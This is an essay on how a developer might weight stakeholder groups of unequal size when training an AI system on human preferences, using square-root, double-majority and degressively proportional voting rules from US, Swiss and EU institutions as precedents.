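# Square-root and degressively proportional weights as precedents for weighting stakeholder groups in AI training

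## The problem of weighting groups of unequal size

Group weighting is the choice of how much each group counts when a developer trains one AI system on the preferences of several groups. A stakeholder group is a set of people whose preferences or interests the developer summarises together, such as the speakers of a language or the patients who will use a medical assistant. These groups are seldom the same size. If every person counts equally, a group of sixty million will outweigh a group of one million whenever the two disagree. Weighting the groups equally instead gives each member of the small group sixty times the say of each member of the large one.

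Political unions have long faced this problem, and most have settled between giving every member equal weight and weighting members in proportion to population. The United States gives every state two senators and allots House seats by population. Governments in the European Union's Council long voted with weights that grew roughly as the square root of population, and seats in the European Parliament rise less than proportionally with population. A developer who dislikes both extremes could borrow one of these compromises. Several are supported by mathematical arguments, and the developer can check whether the premises of those arguments hold for training.

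### How preferences train a system

The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a language model that has learned, from a huge body of text, to continue any text it is given. Such a model makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows one completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gives the right name but then drifts into text about executive orders and an internet gambling deadline. Developers therefore train the model first on questions paired with good answers, and then on human preferences.

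First, an annotator, often a paid worker, sees a prompt with two possible answers and picks the better one. Developers collect these comparisons because most of us find it far easier to recognise a good answer than to write rules for producing one.

The developer then fits a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. The fit usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that an annotator will pick the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

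Finally, the developer optimises the system against the reward model. The system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that strong optimisation turns a small lead in reward into a large lead in how often an answer appears.

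Some methods skip the reward model and train the system directly on the comparisons, but Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that nearly all the same questions about annotators arise with these methods. RLHF is also only one part of how developers now finish a model, and Lambert places it beside training on example answers and training on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Group weights matter for the part where people can reasonably disagree, and they aren't needed where the answer can be checked.

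### Weights that nobody chose

A reward model of this kind gives each answer a single score for everybody. If annotators want the same thing and differ only through inattention, finding that score is a statistical problem. But when they want different things, Halpern and colleagues argue, fitting the model resolves their disagreement by something close to a known voting rule. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, the scores rank answers by what voting theorists call the Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

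That definition leaves open which population the person comes from, and group weights determine how much of that population each group makes up. In ordinary training, the population is whoever supplied the comparisons. The training loss has one equally weighted term per comparison, so a group that supplies 64% of the comparisons gets 64% of the weight, whatever its share of the people who will use the system. A developer who pools the data without mentioning groups therefore still sets their weights through recruitment.

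Screening annotators also affects how much weight each group gets. Coyne reports that when OpenAI chose annotators for its 2022 InstructGPT model, it counted it against applicants if they agreed with the company's own researchers less than 75% of the time. If most members of a group disagreed with those researchers, this screen would give the group very little weight. OpenAI said openly that it aimed to align the model with its researchers' preferences. On that view, annotators merely stand in for the designers, and group weights have no purpose. Coyne thinks weighting by group membership may be appropriate when annotators serve as evidence of what a community wants, or as its representatives. Coyne also mentions the idea that small minorities should have some influence even where their numbers alone would not justify it, but gives no way to calculate how much.

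It is hard to tell from outside how far today's leading models depend on any of this. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the comparisons for the most popular models, but that it is an open question who these workers are, and that the mix of human and AI-generated comparisons is unknown. When an AI model does the labelling, the weights presumably reflect the opinions it picked up in training, which are harder to inspect than a list of annotators.

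There is some evidence that careless pooling serves some groups worse than others. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which standard pooled training left the best-served group 15.9 percentage points ahead of the worst-served. The setting was artificial and noise-free, so I would not carry the figure over to commercial models, but the gap arose in the ordinary way, because the majority dominates what the reward model learns.

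### Rules for setting the weights

A developer who wants to set weights deliberately can choose from many rules. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works on training or steering models to reflect disagreement instead of averaging it away. Researchers in this area use population weighting, equal weighting, consensus and max-min rules, among others, and the survey treats these as expressions of different priorities. A developer therefore cannot choose between them just by measuring people's preferences better.

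Under population weighting, the developer tries to represent each view in proportion to how common it is. Equal weighting gives every group the same weight, whatever its size. Under a consensus rule, the developer looks for answers that people on different sides can accept. A max-min rule directs effort to whichever group the system currently serves worst, regardless of its size. How badly a group is served is a separate matter from how much it should count. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately within one formula, which gives each person a fixed weight and has another setting that favours people whose preferences the training data capture badly.

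A group's weight is the number by which the developer multiplies that group's summary when combining groups. If a fraction P of a group's members prefer some answer and the group has weight w, the combined figure is the sum of w × P over all the groups, with the weights adding up to 1. Wu and Bodhwani give this formula for the case where w is the group's share of the population, and warn that it works only if the groups do not overlap and together cover everyone. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes a similar sum for testing AI systems. The weights in that sum might reflect population size or institutional priority, and Waggoner leaves the choice between them open.

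A group's weight per head is its total weight divided by its number of members. Proportional weighting gives every group the same weight per head. The compromises relevant here give larger groups more total weight but less per head, and most of the simple ones belong to two families.

In the size-exponent family, a group with n members gets weight proportional to n^α, where α is the size exponent. Setting α to 1 gives proportional weighting, 0 gives equal group weighting, and 1/2 gives square-root weighting. If one group is k times as large as another, each member of the smaller group has k^(1 − α) times the weight of each member of the larger. Under square-root weighting, for example, if one group is 100 times as large as another, each member of the smaller group has 10 times the weight of each member of the larger.

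A base-plus-proportional rule gives each group a fixed amount b plus an amount proportional to its size n, for a total weight of b + cn. The weight per member is b/n + c. This approaches c as the group gets larger and grows without limit as n approaches zero, because the group keeps the fixed amount b however few members it has.

Both families describe real institutions. In *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012) found that population raised to the power 0.47 closely fitted the voting weights that governments then held in the EU Council. Germany had 16.3% of the Union's population and about 8.4% of the votes, while Malta had 0.1% of the population and 0.8% of the votes. The US Electoral College follows a base-plus-proportional rule, with two votes for every state and the rest distributed broadly by population. Its base is small, so the result is much nearer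 to proportional. California, with 11.9% of the population, had 10.2% of the votes. *A power-weighted variant of the EU27 Cambridge Compromise* (2011) combines the two families in a scheme for the European Parliament that gives each country five seats and distributes the rest according to population raised to a power.

### Five groups under four rules

This example has five stakeholder groups, A to E, with 64, 25, 9, 1 and 1 million members, 100 million in all. The table shows each group's share of the total weight under four rules, with weight per head in parentheses, scaled so that proportional weighting equals 1.

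| Group | Members (millions) | Proportional | Square root | Equal | Half equal, half proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 64% (1) | 44.4% (0.69) | 20% (0.31) | 42% (0.66) |
| B | 25 | 25% (1) | 27.8% (1.11) | 20% (0.80) | 22.5% (0.90) |
| C | 9 | 9% (1) | 16.7% (1.85) | 20% (2.22) | 14.5% (1.61) |
| D | 1 | 1% (1) | 5.6% (5.56) | 20% (20) | 10.5% (10.5) |
| E | 1 | 1% (1) | 5.6% (5.56) | 20% (20) | 10.5% (10.5) |

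The weights in the square-root column are the roots 8, 5, 3, 1 and 1, each divided by their total of 18. The last column uses a base-plus-proportional rule, in which the developer divides half the weight equally, so each group starts with 10%, and the other half in proportion to size.

The square root and the half-and-half rule give group A similar shares, 44.4% and 42%, but they divide the rest differently. The square root gives more to the middle-sized groups B and C, while the half-and-half rule gives D and E nearly twice what they receive under the square root. A member of D has 8 times the weight of a member of A under the square root, 16 times under the half-and-half rule and 64 times under equal weighting.

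The gap widens for smaller groups. If a sixth group of only 10,000 people is added, the square root gives it just over half a percent of the weight, while the half-and-half rule gives it about 8.3%, nearly all of it from the base. The definition of a group therefore matters a great deal under a rule with a base, more than under the square root, and it matters even more under equal weighting. Wu and Bodhwani note that under equal weighting, splitting one perspective into two can raise its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

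Some developers might favor small groups more than any column in the table does. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which describes a method for combining the predicted answers of demographic groups, includes an "inverse-weighted" option that gives each group weight in proportion to one minus its population share. For the five groups, this would give A 9% of the weight and D and E 24.75% each. Unlike this option, the political compromises here all give a large member at least as much total weight as a small one.

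Suppose everyone in A prefers one answer to a question and everyone else prefers another. With proportional weights, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A's answer a lead in reward of about 0.58, the logarithm of 64/36. With square-root weights, the other answer leads by about 0.22. The optimisation step then magnifies the lead. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised formula, the trained system's odds between two answers are its original odds multiplied by e^(βd), where d is the lead in reward and β is how strongly training favours higher reward. If the system began with even odds and β is 5, it will give A's answer about 95% of the time under proportional weights and about 25% of the time under square-root weights. Real training covers many prompts and fits none of them perfectly, so these numbers are only illustrative. But a shift of 20 points in weight can decide which answer most users see.

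A developer cannot choose between the columns from this arithmetic alone. The political compromises had reasons tied to particular institutions. The square root comes from a calculation Lionel Penrose published in 1946 of a voter's chance of tipping a majority inside a country whose delegate then votes in an international assembly. Even for such assemblies, Kurz and colleagues find that the fair weights move from the square root towards proportionality when opinion divides mainly along national lines. Grimmett (2011), in *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise*, justifies the fixed base in European seat formulas differently, connecting it with the equality of member states in international law. A stakeholder group in a training set usually has no delegate and no treaty, and its members may never have voted on anything together, so it is unclear which of the reasons for giving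 small members extra weight still hold.

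## Counting people, counting groups, and requiring both majorities

Delegates at the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution disagreed over whether to give equal weight to every person or to every group, in this case the states. Under the Articles of Confederation, then in force, each of the thirteen states had one vote in Congress, whatever its population. Delegates from the larger states wanted seats in proportion to population. The convention adopted both rules, one for each chamber of Congress, and required both chambers to pass every law. Switzerland and the European Union have since adopted versions of this arrangement.

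### The case for counting people

James Wilson of Pennsylvania argued that because all of a government's authority comes from the people, equal numbers of people should have equal numbers of representatives. According to the delegates' notes in *Records of the Federal Convention*, Wilson asked on 9 June whether it took 150 Pennsylvanians to balance 50 people from New Jersey. Three weeks later he asked whether the delegates were forming a government for men or for ["the imaginary beings called States"](#). By the estimates then in use, seven of the thirteen states held 24 of every 90 inhabitants, so if each state had an equal vote, those seven could overrule the six states that held the other 66.

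In a speech on 28 June, James Madison of Virginia argued against giving states equal votes because they were equally independent. According to his own notes in the *Records of the Federal Convention*, he said that France, England and Spain might sign a commercial treaty with the prince of Monaco on equal terms, because a treaty lists each side's duties, but would never give Monaco an equal vote in a council that could tax them and raise troops. Since the new Congress would have such powers and use them on individuals, he argued that states should be represented in it by population, as counties already were in state legislatures.

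Madison also doubted that Virginia, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania would combine against the rest, as delegates from the small states feared. He argued that the three states depended on different products (tobacco, fish and flour, respectively), that they had shown no habit of voting together in Congress, and that large powers had historically been rivals more often than allies. Alexander Hamilton added that Delaware, with a tenth of Pennsylvania's population, would lose power if it had only a tenth as many votes, but that nobody in Delaware would be less free.

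### The case for counting states

William Paterson of New Jersey replied that the convention had no mandate to found a nation. He argued that the states had sent delegates to amend a confederacy, whose members are sovereign and therefore equal. He added that a large state's bigger contribution to the treasury didn't entitle it to more votes, since nobody thought a man with forty times his neighbour's property should have forty times the votes. Wilson answered that if persons count and property doesn't, a Pennsylvanian should count as much as a citizen of New Jersey.

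David Brearley, also from New Jersey, objected on more practical grounds that proportional seats would give Virginia 16 votes out of 90 and Georgia one. In Rufus King's notes, Brearley adds that Virginia's 16 members would act together, while the same number of members from several small states could not. He had seen large counties in New Jersey always get their way when they shared an electoral district with small ones. Paterson made a similar point about an old proposal to give the American colonies seats in the British Parliament, where two hundred Americans would have faced five or six hundred British members and been no safer than before. These arguments don't depend on sovereignty. If a large group votes as a bloc, its share of the votes may understate its influence, which is a reason to give it less than a proportional share.

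Luther Martin of Maryland argued that equal votes would do the large states no harm if large and small states had the same interests, and that unequal votes would endanger the small states if their interests differed. But a large state could use the same reasoning to argue against equal votes. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina more or less did so when he warned that small states with a majority of the votes would shift their burdens onto the large ones.

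Settling this requires knowing which groups have separate interests that others are likely to attack. On 30 June, again according to the *Records of the Federal Convention*, Madison agreed that any such group should have some power to defend its interest. But he said the states divided mainly over slavery, not size, so any defensive power should go to the North and the South. He had considered counting only free inhabitants for one chamber and everyone, including enslaved people, for the other, which would have given each region the advantage in one chamber.

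If Madison was right, equal votes protected small states when the real conflict was between North and South. But his own principle of protecting distinct interests also protects bad ones, and in this case it would have given southern slaveholding a defence.

### The Connecticut Compromise and its defence

Teaching American History's *Saturday, June 30, Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787* recounts that Roger Sherman of Connecticut had proposed a compromise on 11 June, under which population would determine representation in the House and each state would have an equal vote in the Senate. William Samuel Johnson, another Connecticut delegate, argued that one chamber should represent the people and the other the states, because the states were both political societies and districts of individuals. When Wilson complained that a minority would rule the majority, their colleague Oliver Ellsworth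 replied that equal votes in only one chamber would give the few no more than a check on the many.

Wilson conceded that a majority of states could not pass a law against a majority of the people, but he objected that governments also fail by doing too little, and the delegates had come to Philadelphia to cure that weakness. Madison thought a majority of states could do three kinds of harm. It could block what most people wanted, withhold its agreement until it got something they did not want, or act directly through any powers that the Senate exercised alone. The Senate now approves treaties and senior appointments without the House.

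Both men were prepared to accept less than strict proportion. Wilson suggested one senator for every 100,000 people, with at least one for each state, and Madison would have accepted this on certain conditions. Benjamin Franklin proposed giving states equal votes on matters affecting their sovereignty and votes in proportion to their contributions on spending.

Neither scheme won. The convention deadlocked, and the delegates elected a committee of eleven (National Park Service, *Equal votes in the Senate?*). The *Records of the Federal Convention* show that on 7 July six states voted to keep equal votes in the Senate, three voted against and two were divided. The whole compromise passed on 16 July by one state. The population count used to allocate House seats included three-fifths of the enslaved population, who could not vote, so even the chamber based on population did not treat people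 equally.

The best-known defence of equal Senate seats, *The Federalist 62* (Publius, 1788), is half-hearted. Publius was probably Madison, who had argued against equal seats and lost seven months earlier. He calls it superfluous to test equal seats by theory, since they came from a bargain. The small states would not have joined a government on the large states' terms, so the large states had to choose the lesser evil. Publius then gives two reasons in favour of equal seats. They recognise the sovereignty that the states retain and help the states keep it, which he says the large states should want too. They also make bad laws harder to pass, because a law needs a majority of the people and then a majority of the states.

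Publius admits that this obstacle may stop good laws too. The essay also repeats, almost unchanged, Madison's objection of 30 June that the protection would make more sense if the small states shared some interest that the others threatened. The large states' control over money reassures Publius, as does the thought that American governments at the time passed too many laws. The argument from bargaining works only where small groups can walk away, and the argument from sovereignty only where the members are sovereign. The argument from caution could apply more widely, to any body that would do more damage by acting wrongly than by failing to act.

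### Two tests instead of one weight

A double majority is a requirement that a proposal win both a set share of the groups and a majority or set share of the people. Suppose each group votes as a unit. Let xᵢ be 1 if group i supports the proposal and 0 if it does not, let pᵢ be its share of the population, and let N be the number of groups. The proposal passes if

Σ pᵢxᵢ ≥ q₁ and (1/N) Σ xᵢ ≥ q₂,

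where q₁ and q₂ are the two quotas, the shares needed to pass. The population test uses proportional weighting and the group test uses equal group weighting. Nobody averages the two.

In general, no intermediate set of weights can produce the same results as requiring both majorities. Suppose there are seven groups, with 30% of the population each in A and B, 20% in C, and 5% each in D, E, F and G. A proposal needs the support of more than half of the people and more than half of the groups.

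| Supporters | Share of people | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, E | 60% | 4 of 7 | Passes |
| B, C, F, G | 60% | 4 of 7 | Passes |
| A, B, C | 80% | 3 of 7 | Fails |
| C, D, E, F, G | 40% | 5 of 7 | Fails |

The two passing coalitions together contain C twice and every other group once, and so do the two failing coalitions. The two pairs therefore have the same total weight, whatever weights the groups have. But two coalitions that each reach a quota must together weigh more than two that each fall short of it, so no single list of weights can reproduce these results.

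A single list of weights can sometimes reproduce a double majority. With the five groups of 64, 25, 9, 1 and 1 million members, a proposal wins simple majorities of both people and groups when A and at least two other groups support it, and not otherwise. The same coalitions win if A has three votes, the others have one each, and a proposal needs five of the seven votes. Even then, the weights only determine which coalitions win. A double majority cannot rank two proposals that both pass, and it needs a status quo to fall back on when a proposal fails. A developer could test an AI system's answers against both majorities, but would still have to choose group weights for the training objective.

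### Congress, the cantons and the Council

The US Congress applies the idea loosely. House members and senators vote as individuals, so a state's two senators may disagree. The states also differ in size far more than they did in 1787. Brearley's most extreme comparison, Virginia against Georgia, was 16 to 1. At the 2020 census, California had 39.5 million residents and Wyoming had 577,000, a ratio of about 69 to 1.

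Switzerland uses a stricter double-majority rule for changes to its constitution, which need a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the cantons, the country's member states. A canton counts as in favour if most of its voters are. Twenty cantons have one vote each and six have half a vote each, for a total of 23, and an amendment needs 12. Zurich and Uri each have one vote, although Zurich has about 1.6 million residents and Uri about 38,000, a ratio of roughly 42 to 1. The smallest canton, Appenzell Innerrhoden, has about 16,500 residents and half a vote, so its weight per head is nearly 50 times Zurich's.

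The two Swiss counts occasionally give different results. In November 2020, 50.7% of voters supported an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses abroad, but it failed because most cantons voted against it.

In the Council of the European Union, one minister votes for each government. Since 2014, a proposal that needs a qualified majority has required support from 55% of member states, or 15 of the current 27, representing 65% of the population (von Ondarza, 2026, *EU-Analytics Nerd Advent Calendar*). The population requirement can be harder to meet. The Nature Restoration Law passed in June 2024 with 20 states in favour but only about 66% of the population, so it would have failed without Austria, which has about 2%.

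A further clause limits the largest states' power to block proposals. Opponents with more than 35% of the population can normally block a proposal, and Germany, France and Italy together have well over that. But the EU treaties require a blocking minority to include at least four states, so if only three governments withhold their support, the proposal passes even when its supporters have less than 65% of the population. A proposal therefore needs the support of either 15 states with 65% of the population or 24 states, whatever their population.

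The US Electoral College, which chooses the president, adds together the two counts used in Congress by giving each state as many electors as it has House and Senate members combined. California has 54 electors and Wyoming has 3, so Wyoming's weight per person is about 3.8 times California's, compared with 69 times in the Senate. Each state's total is a true group weight of the base-plus-proportional kind, and all but two states give all their electors to the candidate who wins the state.

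When the two counts are added together, a surplus in one can make up for a shortfall in the other. Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016 with fewer popular votes than Hillary Clinton, and Jimmy Carter won it in 1976 while carrying 23 of the 50 states. A rule that required a candidate to lead in both popular votes and states would have elected neither Trump nor Carter.

### Deadlock, vetoes and Penrose's objection

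Requiring two majorities makes it harder to change anything. *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* (Słomczyński and Życzkowski, 2007) describes one way to measure this, which is to find the fraction of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass. In the five-group example, 16 of the 32 combinations would pass if only a majority of people were required, and 16 would pass if only a majority of groups were required. Requiring both cuts the number to 11.

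Publius would have answered that this was the intention. A defender could also point to the EU Council, where governments have learned to negotiate first. They vote only after reaching broad agreement, so the Council never rejects a proposal (von Ondarza 2026, *EU Analytics*). But this practice also hides deadlock, since proposals that cannot meet both thresholds mostly never reach a vote. Wilson's worry is strongest where doing nothing is itself dangerous.

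Equal votes for groups also allow a small share of the people to block the rest. At the 2020 census, the 26 least populous US states, enough for a majority of the Senate, had just under 18% of the population of the fifty states. Wilson's seven states had 27%. The imbalance may well grow. *Senate Democracy* includes a projection that by 2040 two-thirds of Americans will have only thirty senators.

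Ellsworth's reply still has some force, because those 26 states cannot pass a law without the House. They are also an unlikely coalition, since they include Vermont and Hawaii as well as Wyoming and the Dakotas. However, Madison's point about extortion doesn't require them all to unite, because a few senators whose votes would complete a majority can ask for something in return.

Lionel Penrose, who devised the square-root rule, had a different objection. In a 1952 remark that Słomczyński and Życzkowski quote, he wrote that requiring one vote by population and another by country would "tend to favour large countries". This is surprising, since the vote by country seems meant to help small ones. Penrose was thinking about voting power, the probability that a voter's vote decides the outcome when all the others vote yes or no at random.

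This can happen with the five groups if each one votes as a unit. A's vote is decisive whenever at least two of the others say yes, which they do in 11 of the 16 possible combinations. Any other group's vote is decisive only when A and exactly one of the remaining three say yes, which happens in 3 of 16 combinations. Scaling these counts to add up to 100% gives A 48% of the voting power and each of the others 13%. B, with 25 million members, has the same power as D, with one million.

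The example is extreme because A has more than half the population, but Słomczyński and Życzkowski list several critics who found a milder version of the same pattern in the EU's double majority. The largest states gain from the population test, the smallest gain from the count of states, and the medium-sized ones lose by comparison. Słomczyński and Życzkowski themselves propose voting weights based on the square root of population.

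A defender of the double majority can reply that real governments don't vote at random. This weakens the calculation, though a constitution has to work under alliances that nobody can predict, and treating them all as equally likely is one way to stay neutral among them. I think the better reply is that the rule also shows the losing side that most of the people and most of the members supported the decision. Someone who values that can accept Penrose's arithmetic and keep the rule, but can't claim that it gives every citizen equal influence.

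### Whether representation changes outcomes

The best evidence comes from court-ordered redistricting in the US. Until the 1960s, most US state legislatures gave rural counties more seats per person than cities and suburbs. In a series of cases that began with *Baker v. Carr* in 1962, the Supreme Court required districts of equal population, and every state redrew its districts within about ten years. *Equal Votes, Equal Money* (Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder, 2000) compares the state money that about 3,100 counties received before and after the change.

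Before the rulings, counties with more seats per person received more state money per person. When the seats were redistributed, the money shifted in the same direction, a pattern the researchers found in 47 of the 48 states they studied. They report that doubling a county's representation raised its state money per person by almost 20%, holding changes in poverty, income and turnout constant. That figure looks a little high, because their coefficient of 0.17 relates the logarithm of money to the logarithm of representation, which implies a rise of about 12.5% for an exact doubling. On either figure, money per person rose much less than proportionally with representation.

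In the version published two years later, Ansolabehere and colleagues (2002) estimate that equal districts redirected about $7 billion a year. Total state transfers grew a good deal over the same period, but equal districts contributed little to that growth. This helps explain why earlier researchers, who had mostly looked at totals, found almost no effect.

Evidence about the US Senate is weaker, because no court has ever changed how its seats are allocated. In *Representation and Public Policy*, Lee (1998) found that over-represented states tend to receive more federal money per person. Some estimates are very large, and one put the gap between Wyoming and California in 1990 at $1,148 per person, about a third of federal spending per person in Wyoming.

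Larcinese, Rizzo and Testa (2013) cite that estimate in *Why Do Small States Receive More Federal Money?* and give good reasons to doubt it. Every state has two senators, so the number of senators per head is two divided by the population, and anything else that varies with population can look like an effect of the Senate. They first reproduced the usual result using federal spending from 1978 to 2002. But the apparent effect was particularly strong for direct payments such as pensions, which politicians find hard to steer, and they found no significant effect for defence.

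Much of the small states' apparent advantage reflected population growth. Budgets adjust slowly, so a fast-growing state loses money per head whether it is large or small. When Larcinese and colleagues separated growth from size, the small-state advantage shrank substantially, and they found some evidence of it only in defence spending.

Pandemic relief avoids part of this problem because the programmes were new. Clemens and Veuger (2021), in *Politics and the Distribution of Federal Funds*, found that each additional senator or representative per million residents predicted another $670 of aid per person across four relief packages. A later analysis for the Cato Institute estimated roughly $1,000. Wyoming has about 5.2 members of Congress per million residents and California about 1.4, so the lower estimate implies a gap of around $2,600 per person, if the relationship holds over the whole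 range.

This measure adds House and Senate members together, as the Electoral College does, so it cannot isolate the effect of equal Senate seats. More money per person is also not always unfair. *Note 33. The Deep Small-State Bias of the U.S. Senate* reports an argument from defenders of the small states that providing the same services costs more per person where few people live.

For the EU Council, the available evidence concerns who loses votes, not who gets money. von Ondarza examined the 97 votes that the Council made public between July 2025 and July 2026. Governments were unanimous in 52 of them, some abstained but none voted no in another 19, and at least one voted no in the remaining 26. Müller (2026), in *Expanding EU majority voting is in the interest of small member states*, draws on this analysis and reports that Hungary was in the minority most often, with Spain and Germany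 among the next most frequent. Size did not seem to be a key factor. The following October, governments voted no in only two of 16 public votes. von Ondarza (2026), in *A vote on EU-China lays bare shifting divisions*, notes that the dissenters were again Germany in one vote and Spain in the other.

Both writers are careful about how much this proves. The Council publishes only some of its votes, and governments usually vote when they already have a majority, so a no vote is often symbolic. Small states may also give way earlier, during negotiations that leave no voting record.

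Müller's case for majority voting rests more on how governments bargain. Under the double majority, large states need the support of a considerable number of small ones. Where every government has a veto, a large state can often defeat a policy by refusing to take part, while the others can often work around a small state's refusal. Most small states seem unconvinced. When eleven governments called for more majority voting in foreign policy in September 2026, the initiative's supporters included six of the nine largest member states and only two of the nine smallest.

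## The square-root law and equal influence for every voter

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, proposed the square-root rule in 1946 for the General Assembly of the United Nations. Machover (2007), in *Penrose's square-root rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, recalls that many people then expected the UN to grow into a kind of world government. Penrose wanted every person to have the same influence over the assembly, whichever country they lived in, and concluded that a country's power should grow with the square root of its population. The Cold War ended the hope of a world government, and most scholars forgot the rule until others rediscovered it in the 1960s.

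The square-root law applies to two-tier voting, in which people vote within groups and the groups' representatives then vote in a council. Each representative casts a single yes-or-no vote for the whole group, following its majority. A citizen can therefore change the council's decision only if their vote decides the group's majority and the group's vote decides the council's outcome.

### The chance of breaking a tie

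Suppose a group has n voters, each equally likely to vote yes or no, and nobody's vote depends on anybody else's. Let n be odd, so that n = 2j + 1. One person's vote decides the result only when the other 2j voters split evenly. Those voters can vote in 2^(2j) equally likely ways, of which (2j)!/(j!)² are ties, so the probability of a tie is

(2j)! / [(j!)² × 2^(2j)].

For large numbers, Stirling's approximation replaces m! with √(2πm) × (m/e)^m. Almost everything then cancels, as Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, show step by step, and what remains is 1/√(πj). Since j is about half of n, each voter decides the group's vote with a probability of about

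√(2/(πn)).

The formula is accurate even for small groups. With 101 voters, the exact probability is 0.0796 and the formula gives 0.0794. In a group of one million, each voter has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of being decisive, and in a group of 64 million, about 1 in 10,000. The larger group has 64 times as many voters, but each person's chance is only 8 times smaller.

When n people vote at random, their votes mostly cancel out, so the number of yes votes nearly always lands within about √n of the halfway mark. That leaves roughly √n likely results, including an exact tie, so the chance of a tie shrinks in proportion to √n rather than n. With 64 times as many voters, a tie is about 8 times less likely, not 64 times.

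*On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (Grimmett, 2018) gives a citizen's total influence as α × β, where α is the probability that the citizen's vote decides the group's position and β is the probability that the group's vote decides the council's. Multiplying them assumes that the groups vote independently. Since α is proportional to 1/√n in a group of n citizens, everyone has the same influence if β is proportional to √n.

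In the example with five groups, A has 64 million members and D has one million, so A should have 8 times D's power in the council. If A had 64 times D's power, in proportion to its population, each member of A would have 8 times the influence of a member of D. If the two groups had equal power, each member of D would have 8 times the influence of a member of A.

### Why square-root weights are not enough

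Penrose's law concerns a group's voting power, which can be very different from its weight. *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* (Słomczyński and Życzkowski, 2006) gives the example of a shareholder with 51% of the votes in a company, who has all of the power if a simple majority decides.

The governments that founded the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, overlooked this difference. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each had an even number of votes. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) point out in *A Priori Voting Power* that Luxembourg therefore had no voting power.

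With proportional weights and a simple majority, A has 64 of the 100 votes and wins whatever the others do. A bare majority inside A, just over 32 million people, can decide for all 100 million, and members of the other four groups have no influence.

Square-root weights give the groups 8, 5, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a simple majority of the 18 is 10. For each group, the other four can vote in 16 ways. A's vote is decisive in 12 of them, B's and C's in 4 each, and D's and E's in 2 each. Dividing by 16 gives the Penrose–Banzhaf power, which is 0.75 for A. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, arrived at the same idea independently in 1965. He was interested in how members compare with one another, so he divided each count by the total, here 24. This gives A 50% of the power, B and C 16.7% each, and D and E 8.3% each.

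B and C have the same power, although B has five votes to C's three and nearly three times as many members. B's two extra votes never change the outcome, because A can pass a proposal with B alone, with C alone, or with D and E together, and without A, a proposal passes only if the other four all agree.

For every person to have equal influence, B would need 27.8% of the power. Under the square-root weights, a member of D has 2.5 times the influence of a member of B and a third more than a member of A. A developer who copied these weights for the five groups would therefore not give every person equal influence, even if the groups voted in a council and all of Penrose's assumptions held.

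### The Jagiellonian Compromise

In 2004 Słomczyński and Życzkowski found that a large council can bring each country's power close to its weight by keeping the square-root weights and changing the quota. They calculated the power of each of the 25 countries then in the EU at a range of quotas. At about 62%, every country's share of the power almost exactly matched its share of the weight. For 27 countries, the best quota was about 61.4%.

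The press named this scheme the Jagiellonian Compromise. It would have given the largest countries more power than the Treaty of Nice, which set the Council's rules at the time, but less than the double majority in the proposed European Constitution. Its quota is close to

q = ½ (1 + √ΣN / Σ√N),

where N is a group's population and each sum runs over all the groups.

Słomczyński and Życzkowski derive the formula from the shape of a bell curve. If every member of a large council votes at random, the total weight of the yes votes roughly follows such a curve, centred on half the council's total weight. A member with weight w is decisive when the others' yes votes fall short of the quota by no more than w, so its power is the area of a strip of width w under the curve. Doubling the width almost exactly doubles the area where the curve is nearly straight, but not near the top, where it bends.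 A bell curve is straightest one standard deviation from its centre, and with square-root weights the formula sets the quota at that point.

The formula gives 64.9% for the 15 EU members of 1995, 62.2% for the 25 of 2004 and 61.6% for the 27 of 2007. Direct calculation gives best-fitting quotas of 64.4%, 62.0% and 61.5%.

It is less clear that such an exact fit is worth having. Grimmett calculated the power of the 27 current member states under square-root weights at two quotas. With a simple majority, Germany has 9.96% of the weight and 10.41% of the power, while the smallest countries have between 2% and 3% less power than their share of the weight. At the Jagiellonian quota, every country's power is within 0.3% of its weight. But proposals then pass less often, and each country's vote is decisive less often. The sum of the 27 countries' chances of being decisive falls by 38%, so citizens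 have less influence overall, although it is divided slightly more equally.

A simple majority keeps members' voting power roughly proportional to their weights because there are many members. Penrose believed that at a quota of one half, the ratio between two members' powers approaches the ratio between their weights as the number of members grows. Lindner and Machover (2004) proved this for some special cases in *LS Penrose's limit theorem*. Simulations in *L S Penrose's limit theorem* (2005) support it for Penrose–Banzhaf power at a quota of 50% but not at other fixed quotas.

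Grimmett concludes that theory gives little reason to prefer one reasonable quota to another and that politicians should choose. Machover considers the Jagiellonian quota close to ideal but thinks that, with 27 members, any quota between about 55% and 69% would give citizens nearly equal influence.

### Five groups are too few

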